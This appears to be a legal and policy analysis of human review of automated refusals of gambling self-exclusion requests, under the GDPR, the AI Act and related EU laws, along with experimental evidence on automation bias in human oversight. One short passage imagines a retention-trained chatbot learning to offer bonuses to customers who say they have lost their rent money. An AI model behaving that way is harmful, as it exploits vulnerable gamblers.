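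For gambling operators, this matters most when software freezes an account with a large balance. A suspension that only stops play is less serious, since few customers earn their living from gambling. Verdier's remark fits refusals of self-exclusion well, but applying it to every protective block would be a mistake, because customers at Petfre and Paddy Power Betfair lost money while the process waited for staff.

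### Laws with more specific rules

Other EU laws settle some points that the GDPR leaves open. None normally applies to a gambling operator that refuses a self-exclusion request, but they show what a clearer rule could look like.

The Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps such as Uber. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, even for a brief suspension. The platform must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and offer the worker a contact person to discuss the facts with. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks.

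The directive also requires that staff who oversee the automated systems have the competence, training and authority to override them, and it forbids the platform to dismiss or discipline them for doing so. The GDPR has no such rule. It would be valuable in gambling, because an employee who excludes a profitable customer costs the employer money.

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness, even if the assessment is not solely automated. This avoids the dispute in the Uber case, because a borrower does not need to prove that an employee's part was symbolic. Under Article 18, human intervention includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance for the borrower to express a view, and a review of both the assessment and the lending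 decision.

Under the Digital Services Act, users whose accounts are suspended for breaking an online platform's rules have at least six months to complain. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Software may still make the original decision. The wording is also looser than in the Platform Work Directive, because staff can supervise a decision without taking it themselves. A platform might arguably comply by having one person supervise many replies proposed by software.

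| Law | Decisions covered | What a person must do | Time limit for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Solely automated decisions with a significant effect, based on contract or consent | Review the decision if the customer asks | One month, plus two if necessary |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Solely automated decisions with a significant effect | Review the decision if the customer asks | One month, plus two if necessary |
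| Platform Work Directive | Restriction, suspension or termination of a worker's account | Take the decision, then review it if the worker asks | Two weeks |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | Explain and review the assessment if the borrower asks | No fixed number of days |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Complaints about content decisions and account suspensions | Supervise the decision on the complaint | "Timely", with no fixed number of days |

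Of these models, the Platform Work Directive would be the easiest to adapt to self-exclusion. The rule would be that only a person may refuse a request, and an operator can adopt it voluntarily. If that person properly considers each refusal before the customer receives it, the review counts as human involvement and the refusal falls outside Article 22. The rule also helps customers who don't know they can ask for human intervention. Nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know this, according to a survey by the Dutch authority reported by PPC Land.

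### Is a month too long?

The one-month limit in the GDPR is reasonable for a disputed account closure. If a bookmaker believes that a customer used a bot, the reviewer may need betting logs, device records and the customer's explanation of how he placed the bets. The customer can't gamble in the meantime, but he isn't losing more money each day. If the closure was wrong, the operator can reopen the account and release the balance. The delay is harder on a customer who urgently needs that balance, so the operator should return any undisputed money before the review ends.

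A refused self-exclusion is different because the most important evidence is usually a single message, which takes a minute to read. The harm grows by the hour, as it did for the Australian and Petfre customers, but a reviewer could take four weeks to answer a challenge and still be within the GDPR's outer limit.

A month is only the maximum, and "without undue delay" should mean hours here. The Platform Work Directive's two weeks would also be too long. The Malta Gaming Authority's 24-hour target for email and chat requests is a better benchmark, though still long for a customer who is gambling at that moment.

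Operators don't need trained reviewers on duty overnight if software suspends deposits and bets as soon as a customer asks to be excluded or challenges a refusal. A customer who does so at three in the morning can then wait until nine for a review without losing any more money on that account.

The one-month period also starts only when the operator receives a challenge, so even a very short review deadline would not protect a customer whose request the chatbot missed.

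### One refusal, reviewed twice

In the earlier example, the customer asked at 21:14 to be shut out "until payday" because she could not stop. The software refused her request and suspended her account. At 21:20 she replied that payday didn't matter, that she needed to be blocked, and that she also played on the operator's bingo site.

In a token review, the case reaches an employee at 09:05 the next morning. He sees the chatbot's one-line summary that the customer wanted less than the minimum period and disagrees with the refusal. He cannot open the conversation from that screen, and he has a target of two minutes per case. He has two buttons, one to uphold the refusal and one to send the case to a team that answers within five working days.

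He asks the customer nothing. He checks that the shortest exclusion is six months, which it is, and that "until payday" is less than that, which is also true. He then upholds the refusal and writes:

> 09:07. Reviewed. Customer asked for less than the minimum period. Decision correct.

Closing the case automatically lifts the suspension, so the customer can deposit again at 09:07. The employee has made no factual error. He checked whether the software had applied the rule correctly, but her complaint was that it had misinterpreted her request. The operator can now say that a human reviewed the refusal, although the review has left the customer worse off than if nobody had opened the case.

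In a meaningful review, the case goes to an employee on the evening shift. She sees the whole conversation, the category the software assigned, the rule it applied, that day's deposits and any other accounts that may belong to the customer. She notices that the customer said she could not stop, and that the software did not take this into account. The new message makes clear what the customer meant.

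The reviewer still needs to ask one question, because the customer has to agree to the length of the exclusion. She asks whether the customer wants six months, the shortest period available, and says the account will stay blocked until the customer answers. She doesn't ask the customer to prove that she has a gambling problem or to explain why she changed her mind about payday.

The reviewer can impose the exclusion herself on every brand the operator runs. She can also stop marketing, return the balance and keep the suspension in place if the customer doesn't reply. Her record reads:

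> At 21:31 on 3 March I read the full chat. The customer had asked to be shut out "until payday" and said she could not stop. The software treated this as a request for less than a month and refused it. At 21:20 she told us that the date did not matter and that she also has a bingo account. She has made five deposits since 18:00, totalling £640. I offered six months and she accepted at 21:38. I changed the refusal to a self-exclusion until 3 September on both sites. The bingo account was under an older email address, but her date of birth and card number match. At 21:44 I checked that neither account accepts deposits. I stopped marketing, returned her balance of £12.40 and sent confirmation. I told the chatbot team that the software should offer six months, not refuse, when someone asks for a shorter period.

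The second review takes 13 minutes instead of two, most of it spent waiting for the customer and checking the bingo account. It would have been just as meaningful if the refusal had stood. Suppose the customer had confirmed that she wanted only three weeks, not a six-month exclusion. The reviewer could have offered a three-week break under the operator's time-out scheme and recorded why she had not imposed a self-exclusion. If the customer later complained, the operator could show what the customer had asked for, what the reviewer had considered and why the refusal stood.

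## What does the AI Act add, and does it reach a gambling chatbot?

Article 22 of the GDPR covers individual decisions and the people they affect, while the AI Act mainly regulates the systems that make or support such decisions. The Act's main duties, including human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems, and a text chatbot that handles self-exclusion requests is almost certainly not one. A few lighter duties still apply to the chatbot, and some other gambling systems probably are high-risk.

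The Act also covers some operators outside the EU. Article 2, as amended and reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to deployers established in the EU and to those elsewhere whose systems produce output for use in the EU. A bookmaker in Gibraltar with customers in Dublin must therefore comply. So must one established in Malta, apparently even when its chatbot is talking to a customer in Leeds. A British operator with only British customers has no duties under the Act.

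### What must the provider build?

Under Article 14, the provider does most of the work of designing human oversight. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. The amount of oversight depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

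Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reproduce the full article in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* It lists five things that the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". If a self-exclusion chatbot were high-risk, its overseers would have to be able to:

- understand what the chatbot can and can't do, and notice faults, such as a sudden fall in the number of requests it recognises
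- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, for example by knowing that the label "complaint" is the software's best guess and doesn't rule out a self-exclusion request in the same message
- disregard, override or reverse its output, for example by excluding a customer it has refused
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

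A factory robot is usually safe when it stops moving, but a chatbot that goes offline may leave customers unable to exclude themselves from gambling. To stop in a safe state, the system would have to send them to a working form or a member of staff.

The AI Act's provision on automation bias appears to be the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act names (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). But the provider only has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify, which a line of text on the screen could satisfy. They argue that providers should have to take measures that work, because the Act requires oversight to be effective.

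It is not obvious how a regulator would check whether human oversight works. Langer and colleagues describe two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist to check, for example, whether staff have been trained and whether there is a stop button. This takes little effort, but an operator could pass while its staff overlook most errors. Researchers could instead watch overseers at work and measure how many bad outputs they catch. This gives much better evidence but takes time and expertise, and nobody has settled whether the operator should repeat the test after each software update or change of staff.

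Proving bias in one customer's case would be harder still, because a single wrong decision can have many causes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the conditions in which staff worked, including the time stamps on their decisions. An employee who closed 300 cases at eight seconds each, for example, probably did not review them carefully.

### What must the deployer do?

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use and report the problem if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. That is not long for a gambling complaint. In the Revolut case, Miss H learned of the gambling block about five months after she first told the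 bank she was gambling compulsively.

The article does not mention automation bias, though deployers control many of its causes, such as workload and tiredness. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers must still enable their staff to stay aware of the bias, to the extent that deployers control its causes, because Article 14 helps to determine what training and support are necessary. It is less clear whether deployers must also lighten workloads, since doing so can make the bias less likely without making anyone more aware of it.

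If a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about people, Article 26(11) requires the deployer to tell them that it is using the system. Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation. This right applies to most Annex III systems, when the deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

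Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated. A customer could ask for an explanation even if an employee had carefully considered the system's output before deciding. But the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so customers facing solely automated decisions would normally rely on the GDPR, as the customer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* did.

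### How does a system become high-risk?

Some AI systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Other high-risk systems are those with a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The European Commission describes this list as exhaustive in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system.

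Human involvement does not change that purpose. An operator can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by giving a person a meaningful part in the decision, but a high-risk system under the AI Act remains high-risk even if a person approves everything it produces. A provider can exempt a system on the list if the system does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, and does not profile people. According to the European Commission, the type of human involvement can help show that a task is minor, but a provider can't obtain the exemption just by adding a human step.

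According to the law firm Arendt, the consultation on the draft guidelines ran from 19 May to 23 July 2026, and the European Commission does not appear to have published a final version as of early December. Even the final version will not be binding. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that only the CJEU can interpret the Act with authority.

Some gambling software may not be AI under the Act, which defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate its output. A program that compares two birth dates, or opens the self-exclusion form when a customer types a listed phrase, probably infers nothing, in which case none of the Act applies to it. The simplest software then has the fewest duties, as it does under the ICO's approach to fixed rules.

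### The self-exclusion chatbot

The nearest heading in Annex III, access to essential private and public services, covers only four uses: decisions about public benefits, creditworthiness assessments, risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and the handling of emergency calls. A chatbot that closes gambling accounts does none of these.

The European Commission's draft guidelines support, by analogy, the conclusion that a gambling chatbot is not high-risk. The Commission places customer-support systems that help people fill in a credit application outside the high-risk class, as long as they take no part in the credit assessment. It treats software that handles complaints about loan refusals the same way. If these systems are not high-risk, a chatbot that deals with betting accounts is very unlikely to be.

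A chatbot that passes suicidal messages to staff as a priority probably isn't on the list. It looks a little like a system for sorting emergency calls, but the customer is contacting a bookmaker, not an ambulance service.

The answer may change if the chatbot handles speech. Annex III lists emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data produced by technical processing of their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The meaning of a typed sentence is not biometric data, but a tremor in somebody's voice probably is. A telephone bot that analyses the caller's tone for distress would therefore probably be high-risk, while one that only processes a transcript of the same call would not. This is awkward because an operator might well add tone analysis to catch requests that the words alone do not reveal.

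### Matching customers against a register

No use listed in Annex III covers a private operator's online check of names and birth dates against a register. The rules on public benefits apply to systems used by or on behalf of public authorities, and a regulator may run the register, as in the Netherlands. But the European Commission's examples are services such as healthcare, unemployment benefit and social housing. A register could arguably count as a public service for vulnerable people, but checking whether someone is barred from gambling is quite different from assessing whether they qualify for assistance.

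The rules are different if a casino's cameras compare everyone who walks in with photographs of excluded customers. Such a system identifies people from a database without their active involvement, which meets the Act's definition of remote biometric identification. Annex III lists these systems where the law allows their use. Article 14 also bars the casino from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

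At a casino door, two employees can look at a photograph before the visitor reaches the tables, so the delay does little harm. The rule also protects a visitor who merely resembles somebody on the register, whose protection under the GDPR is uncertain. Annex III excludes one-to-one verification, such as when an online operator compares a customer's selfie with her passport to confirm that she is who she says she is.

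### Software that looks for signs of harm

Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, doesn't include harm-detection models, even though they profile customers, may produce health data and can lead to the closure of an account. The Act's rule on profiling doesn't add them to the list, because it only prevents a provider from exempting a system that Annex III already covers.

The omission makes more sense given that the section on essential services addresses the risk that software will wrongly deny people access, while the main danger with self-exclusion is that software will wrongly let them keep gambling. The European Commission considers a service essential if people need it to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living, and if exclusion from it would affect them about as seriously as losing housing, electricity or telecommunications.

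This also makes the gap hard to close. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the existing areas and only if they pose a risk comparable to the uses already listed. Gambling is difficult to describe as an essential service, so the EU's legislators would probably have to amend the Act itself.

### Affordability checks

In an affordability check, the operator estimates how much a customer can afford to lose, sometimes with data from a credit agency. Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score as high-risk, so systems that run affordability checks are the hardest of the ordinary online systems to classify.

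The European Commission defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to meet their obligations to pay for a service or repay credit. A customer who deposits money before betting owes the operator nothing, so a check on whether she can afford her losses probably falls outside this definition, even if it uses the same data a bank would.

The draft guidelines support a second argument that a gambling chatbot falls outside this part of Annex III. They limit it to essential private services and exclude premium credit cards, margin trading and loans for leisure or travel. By the same reasoning, a betting account is not essential either. The weakness of this argument is that the limit comes from the draft and the section heading. The listed use itself refers to creditworthiness and credit scores, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, and a court could read it more widely.

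An operator that lets customers bet on credit is in a weaker position, because it has to assess whether they will repay. It would need to rely on the argument about essential services, and under the draft the provider must show that its system is intended solely for non-essential services.

The credit agency's scoring system is high-risk if the agency also intends its scores for mortgages or ordinary loans. That does not seem to make the bookmaker a deployer when it only buys a score. The agency runs the system, and the European Commission says compliance should be assessed only for the high-risk purpose.

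### What applies to every chatbot?

Article 50 requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026) notes that the transparency duties apply regardless of when the system first came onto the market, so an old support chatbot is not exempt.

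A customer who knows she is talking to a machine may use plainer words or phone the operator instead. But Article 50 does not give her a right to be transferred to a person, or require the operator to tell her that software has refused her request, which is a matter for the GDPR. An operator could comply with Article 50 by labelling the chat window and still miss every request typed into it.

Article 5 bans certain AI practices, including the use of a system that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

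It is unclear whether a gambling disorder counts as a disability for this purpose. A long-term mental impairment can count, and a gambling disorder may last for years, but there seems to be no ruling on this. Severe debt might qualify as an economic situation, although the Act's recitals give extreme poverty as their example.

An honest failure to recognise a request is unlikely to breach the ban, because "exploits" suggests more than a mistake. However, the operator need not have intended to change the customer's behaviour, since an effect is enough. The risk is much greater if an operator trains its chatbot to retain customers and the chatbot learns to offer bonuses to people who write that they have lost the rent money. Human staff made similar offers in the Australian and Canadian cases described earlier. Software could make them to thousands of customers, and an operator that had seen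 the figures would find it difficult to call the pattern an accident.

Article 4 covers AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of it. Since the July 2026 amendment, they must only take measures to support its development and need not guarantee a specific level for any individual. They must still take account of the people on whom they use the system. For a gambling chatbot, these include customers in crisis, so a general course on how language models work would leave out an important part of the subject.

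### When do the rules apply?

The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the main duties for Annex III systems, which would otherwise have applied a few days later. The chatbot rules went ahead on schedule, as Fadilpašić pointed out in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (2026).

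| Date | Rules that start to apply | Gambling systems affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on exploiting vulnerabilities (Article 5) and AI literacy (Article 4, since relaxed) | Any AI system |
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Chatbots and voice bots |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for Annex III systems, including Articles 14 and 26 | Face matching at casino doors, probably voice analysis |
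| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Probably none |

Article 86 already applies, but it depends on the Annex III classification, so it presumably has no practical effect before December 2027 either.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still being developed.

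### Does good oversight take a decision out of Article 22?

The AI Act leaves the GDPR in place, so an operator using a high-risk system may have to comply with both Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR.

| | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | The design and supervision of a high-risk system | A solely automated decision with a significant effect |
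| Who must comply | The provider, with the deployer supplying the staff under Article 26 | The controller, usually the operator |
| What people must be able to do | Monitor, override and stop the system | Review the individual decision |
| Can the customer demand it? | No | Yes, if the decision is based on contract or consent |

A casino could buy a high-risk system with clear explanations, warnings about automation bias and an override button, and train its staff well. If the staff still accept almost every result, has a person made the decisions?

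Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be solely automated. They rely on SCHUFA, where the CJEU looked at how strongly the score determined the lender's decision, not just who was formally responsible for it. The Act's duties concern how providers and deployers design a system and organise its supervision, and they can do both well while the software still determines the result in practice.

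A 2021 joint opinion by the EU's data protection authorities is more optimistic. Laux and Ruschemeier report that the authorities thought qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The two views are compatible if "could" means that oversight makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. Good oversight makes it more likely that staff will exercise real judgement. But if a customer complains under Article 22, the operator still has to show that they did, and it can't do that by producing the supplier's Article 14 paperwork.

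*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person without whom a process can produce no decision from one who can change or stop a process that otherwise runs by itself. The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to call for the first role, while Article 14 of the AI Act calls for the second, filled by someone with the preparation and ability to intervene. An employee who clicks "approve" on every case fills the first role but protects nobody. Baum and Laux therefore think that well-run supervision may protect people better than a human step in each decision.

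Missed requests are a good example in their favour. Even if a person must approve every refusal, the chatbot can't submit a request it never recognised. A supervisor who follows the conversations might notice that a message treated as a complaint about rent money was a plea to be excluded.

However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to Article 22 because it compares good supervision with poor human review. The Amsterdam judges refused to count Uber's symbolic reviews as human involvement, and regulators expect a person's part in a decision to be meaningful. Baum and Laux acknowledge that their point concerns the wording of Article 22.

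Timing is a bigger difficulty. Baum and Laux distinguish supervisors who watch a system live from those who review its logs later. Only live supervisors can change a decision in progress, while later review improves the system for future customers. Someone who reads Friday's chats on Monday may fix the chatbot, but a customer whose request it missed has already had the weekend to gamble. Baum and Laux also warn that live supervisors must stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from taking part in the process.

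Refusals of self-exclusion should be few enough for an operator to have a person decide each one and a different person supervise the rest of the chatbot's traffic. Baum and Laux recommend a similar separation when staff who take part in decisions must also oversee the system, because taking part can make them lose the critical distance that supervision requires.

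## How often does human review correct the machine?

No published study seems to have measured how often reviewers correct refused self-exclusion requests. In experiments on other tasks, people caught between a fifth and four fifths of a system's errors, depending on the task and the kind of error. Reviewers can also change an output that was right. For self-exclusion, failing to correct a wrong refusal is usually worse, because it leaves a customer able to gamble.

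### The sceptical case

Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his view that policies requiring human oversight rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green also argued that these policies do harm because they let a public body adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the employee who checks it, and avoid responsibility for the results.

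Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. According to *Humanwashing*, people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone, and the losses came in decision tasks. But a team that does worse than the software alone can still do better than staff working without it.

The review also found that adding a person lowered performance where the software was better than people and improved it where the software was not. A trained employee probably understands "until payday" better than a chatbot that looks for listed phrases, so human review of such a chatbot should help. It is less clear that the employee would improve on the newest language models.

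### Experiments in hiring and lending

In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

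About a third of the professionals chose without a model's grades. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the grades might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both models equally, but only slightly. When a model clearly ranked one applicant higher, they chose that person about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Professionals who chose alone favoured women, but the generic model still led those who used it to discriminate against women overall. With the fair model, the gender bias disappeared.

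Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals often overrode the models, but not selectively, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. The warning about discrimination didn't keep the bias out of their decisions, which is a bad sign for any law that relies on making overseers aware of a problem.

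A second experiment found far more deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to pick three of five candidates for a job interview, with four minutes for each vacancy. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations and made some of them racially biased. People chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they saw no recommendation or a neutral one, but they followed biased recommendations in favouring one group up to 90% of the time.

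That figure is probably too pessimistic for self-exclusion. The researchers had matched the competing candidates for quality, so no single choice looked wrong and the bias showed only across many choices. When a chatbot wrongly refuses a self-exclusion, however, the evidence is usually in one message.

Some research on recruiters is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), the software's lists of recommended candidates scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer. The candidates recruiters then clicked on or contacted from those lists scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched without recommendations scored 0.813.

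A reviewer who overrides the machine more often isn't necessarily a better one. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes research from 2018 on managers who were given job-test results to guide their hiring. Those who appeared to hire against the tests' recommendations made worse hires on average.

### Checking what a language model produces

Language models can state wrong answers as fluently as right ones. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people respond to this in three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. In the first, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others.

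When people solving puzzles consulted a chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer about 80% of the time. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot were also nearly 12 percentage points more confident in their answers, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

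These people wanted help with a puzzle, but a reviewer whose job is to look for mistakes should do better. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to each check ten greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the suggested figures themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on the same task, and labelled them as AI output.

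Participants caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when they had to apply the definitions printed on the screen to spot the error.

A misread self-exclusion request is more like the last kind of error. In the token review of "until payday", for example, every fact the employee checked was correct.

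### What employers believed about their own reviews

In recruitment, most employers thought that their automated tools only supported decisions made by people, according to *Meaningful human involvement*, published in 2026 by the ICO, the UK regulator. The evidence indicated that in practice they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

The ICO gives the example of a tool that marks job candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score, but looks at the green candidates first, reviews some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to issue them.

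Within one recruitment round, a person may properly consider the successful candidates while software in effect rejects the others. The same could easily happen at a gambling operator. If software ranks chats by how likely they are to contain a self-exclusion request, and staff read them in that order, staff will spend the least time on the requests the software has failed to recognise.

Surveys of employers would not reveal the problem, because the managers in the recruitment study would presumably have said that they checked the machine's outputs. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight.

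This is the closest thing to field evidence for Green's loophole, because the rejected candidates got neither a real review nor, presumably, the safeguards for automated decisions.

### Why a reversal rate proves little

The largest figures on corrected decisions come from online platforms, where users can appeal against removed posts and suspended accounts under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025 from the reports of the largest platforms.

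Reversal rates vary widely between platforms. YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions that users challenged, and the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5%. SHEIN's reviewers may be correcting a very inaccurate system, or they may be giving in to nearly everyone who complains. YouTube may make few mistakes, review complaints carelessly or receive many unfounded ones. The published figures also don't separate decisions made by software from those made by staff.

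Two reviewers can have the same reversal rate even if one corrects far more errors than the other. Suppose customers contest 100 refusals, of which 40 are wrong. A careful reviewer reverses exactly those 40, while a careless one reverses 40 at random. Both have a reversal rate of 40%, but the careless reviewer on average corrects only 16 of the wrong refusals, leaves 24 standing, and overturns 24 that were right.

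Appeals to outside bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms out of court, such as the one described in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), provide a partial check. According to the European Commission, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. According to Maynard, 85.5% of 7,770 decisions in the second half of that year went against platforms.

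That suggests the platforms' own reviewers uphold many bad decisions, but people who persist after losing an appeal probably have stronger cases than most. Users submitted only about one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided.

To judge reviewers, an operator has to know which refusals were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many decisions nobody can establish the true outcome. For example, no one can say for certain whether a rejected job applicant would have been good at the job. Mistakes are easier to identify in self-exclusion, because the operator can usually ask the customer what she meant.

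### The arithmetic of review on request

Reviewers can only correct the cases that reach them. Suppose an operator's software wrongly refuses 100 self-exclusion requests. If ten of those customers contest the refusal and reviewers correct 70% of the contested cases, seven customers get their exclusion and 93 wrongful refusals stand.

Better reviewers would hardly change this. The table shows what happens under different assumptions, all of them invented.

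| Arrangement | Refusals a person reads | Share corrected | Corrected | Still standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review on request | 10 | 70% | 7 | 93 |
| Review on request, perfect reviewers | 10 | 100% | 10 | 90 |
| Review on request, with a one-tap challenge in the refusal message | 40 | 70% | 28 | 72 |
| A person reads every refusal first, poor reviewers | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| A person reads every refusal first, good reviewers | 100 | 70% | 70 | 30 |

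Reviewers who read all 100 refusals but correct only 20% of them still correct more than perfect reviewers who see only the ten that customers contest. That 20% matches how often people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, though staff reading chat messages may not do equally badly. At a 70% success rate, review on request would correct half of the refusals only if more than 70 of the 100 customers complained, which is unlikely.

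The table also assumes that the software recorded all 100 cases as refusals. If it missed 60 of the requests, there would be only 40 refusals to review. Good reviewers who read all 40 would correct 28, leaving 72 customers without an exclusion. Only a search through the conversations that nobody contested could find the 60 missed requests.

### What makes reviewers catch more errors?

The evidence is strongest for feedback. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid half of the 450 participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

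The design can't separate the effect of feedback from that of money. Beck and colleagues found that a bonus alone made no difference, which suggests that feedback was responsible, although their bonus was only £0.75 and went only to the most accurate tenth of participants. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback on their own or the AI's performance. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on both their performance and their potential biases. An operator could do this by telling reviewers what later happened to the customers whose refusals they upheld.

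More time helps, but only to a limited extent. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit cut the share of puzzles that people solved alone from 46.9% to 32.6%. It did not reliably change how often they followed the chatbot's wrong answers, which people with unlimited time also followed about three times in four. In Beck and colleagues' statistical models, people who spent longer on the task missed fewer errors but also changed more correct figures. Neither study compared the two-minute target from the earlier example with a longer one.

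A reviewer who sees the software's answer first may never form an independent view. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to decide before seeing it. An operator could show the reviewer the customer's message without the chatbot's label and ask what the customer wants. This would be harder when the customer has requested the review, because the reviewer already knows that the software refused. The operator could hide this by mixing contested messages with ordinary ones.

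*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that seeing an AI's answer can also make people hide their doubts, even when the answer is wrong and accuracy is rewarded. That would be a serious problem in self-exclusion, where a reviewer who isn't sure what a customer meant should ask her.

Adding an explanation to the software's answer does not reliably help. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely too much on the software, and they reduce this overreliance only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. When the software refuses a self-exclusion request, the best explanation is probably the customer's own message.

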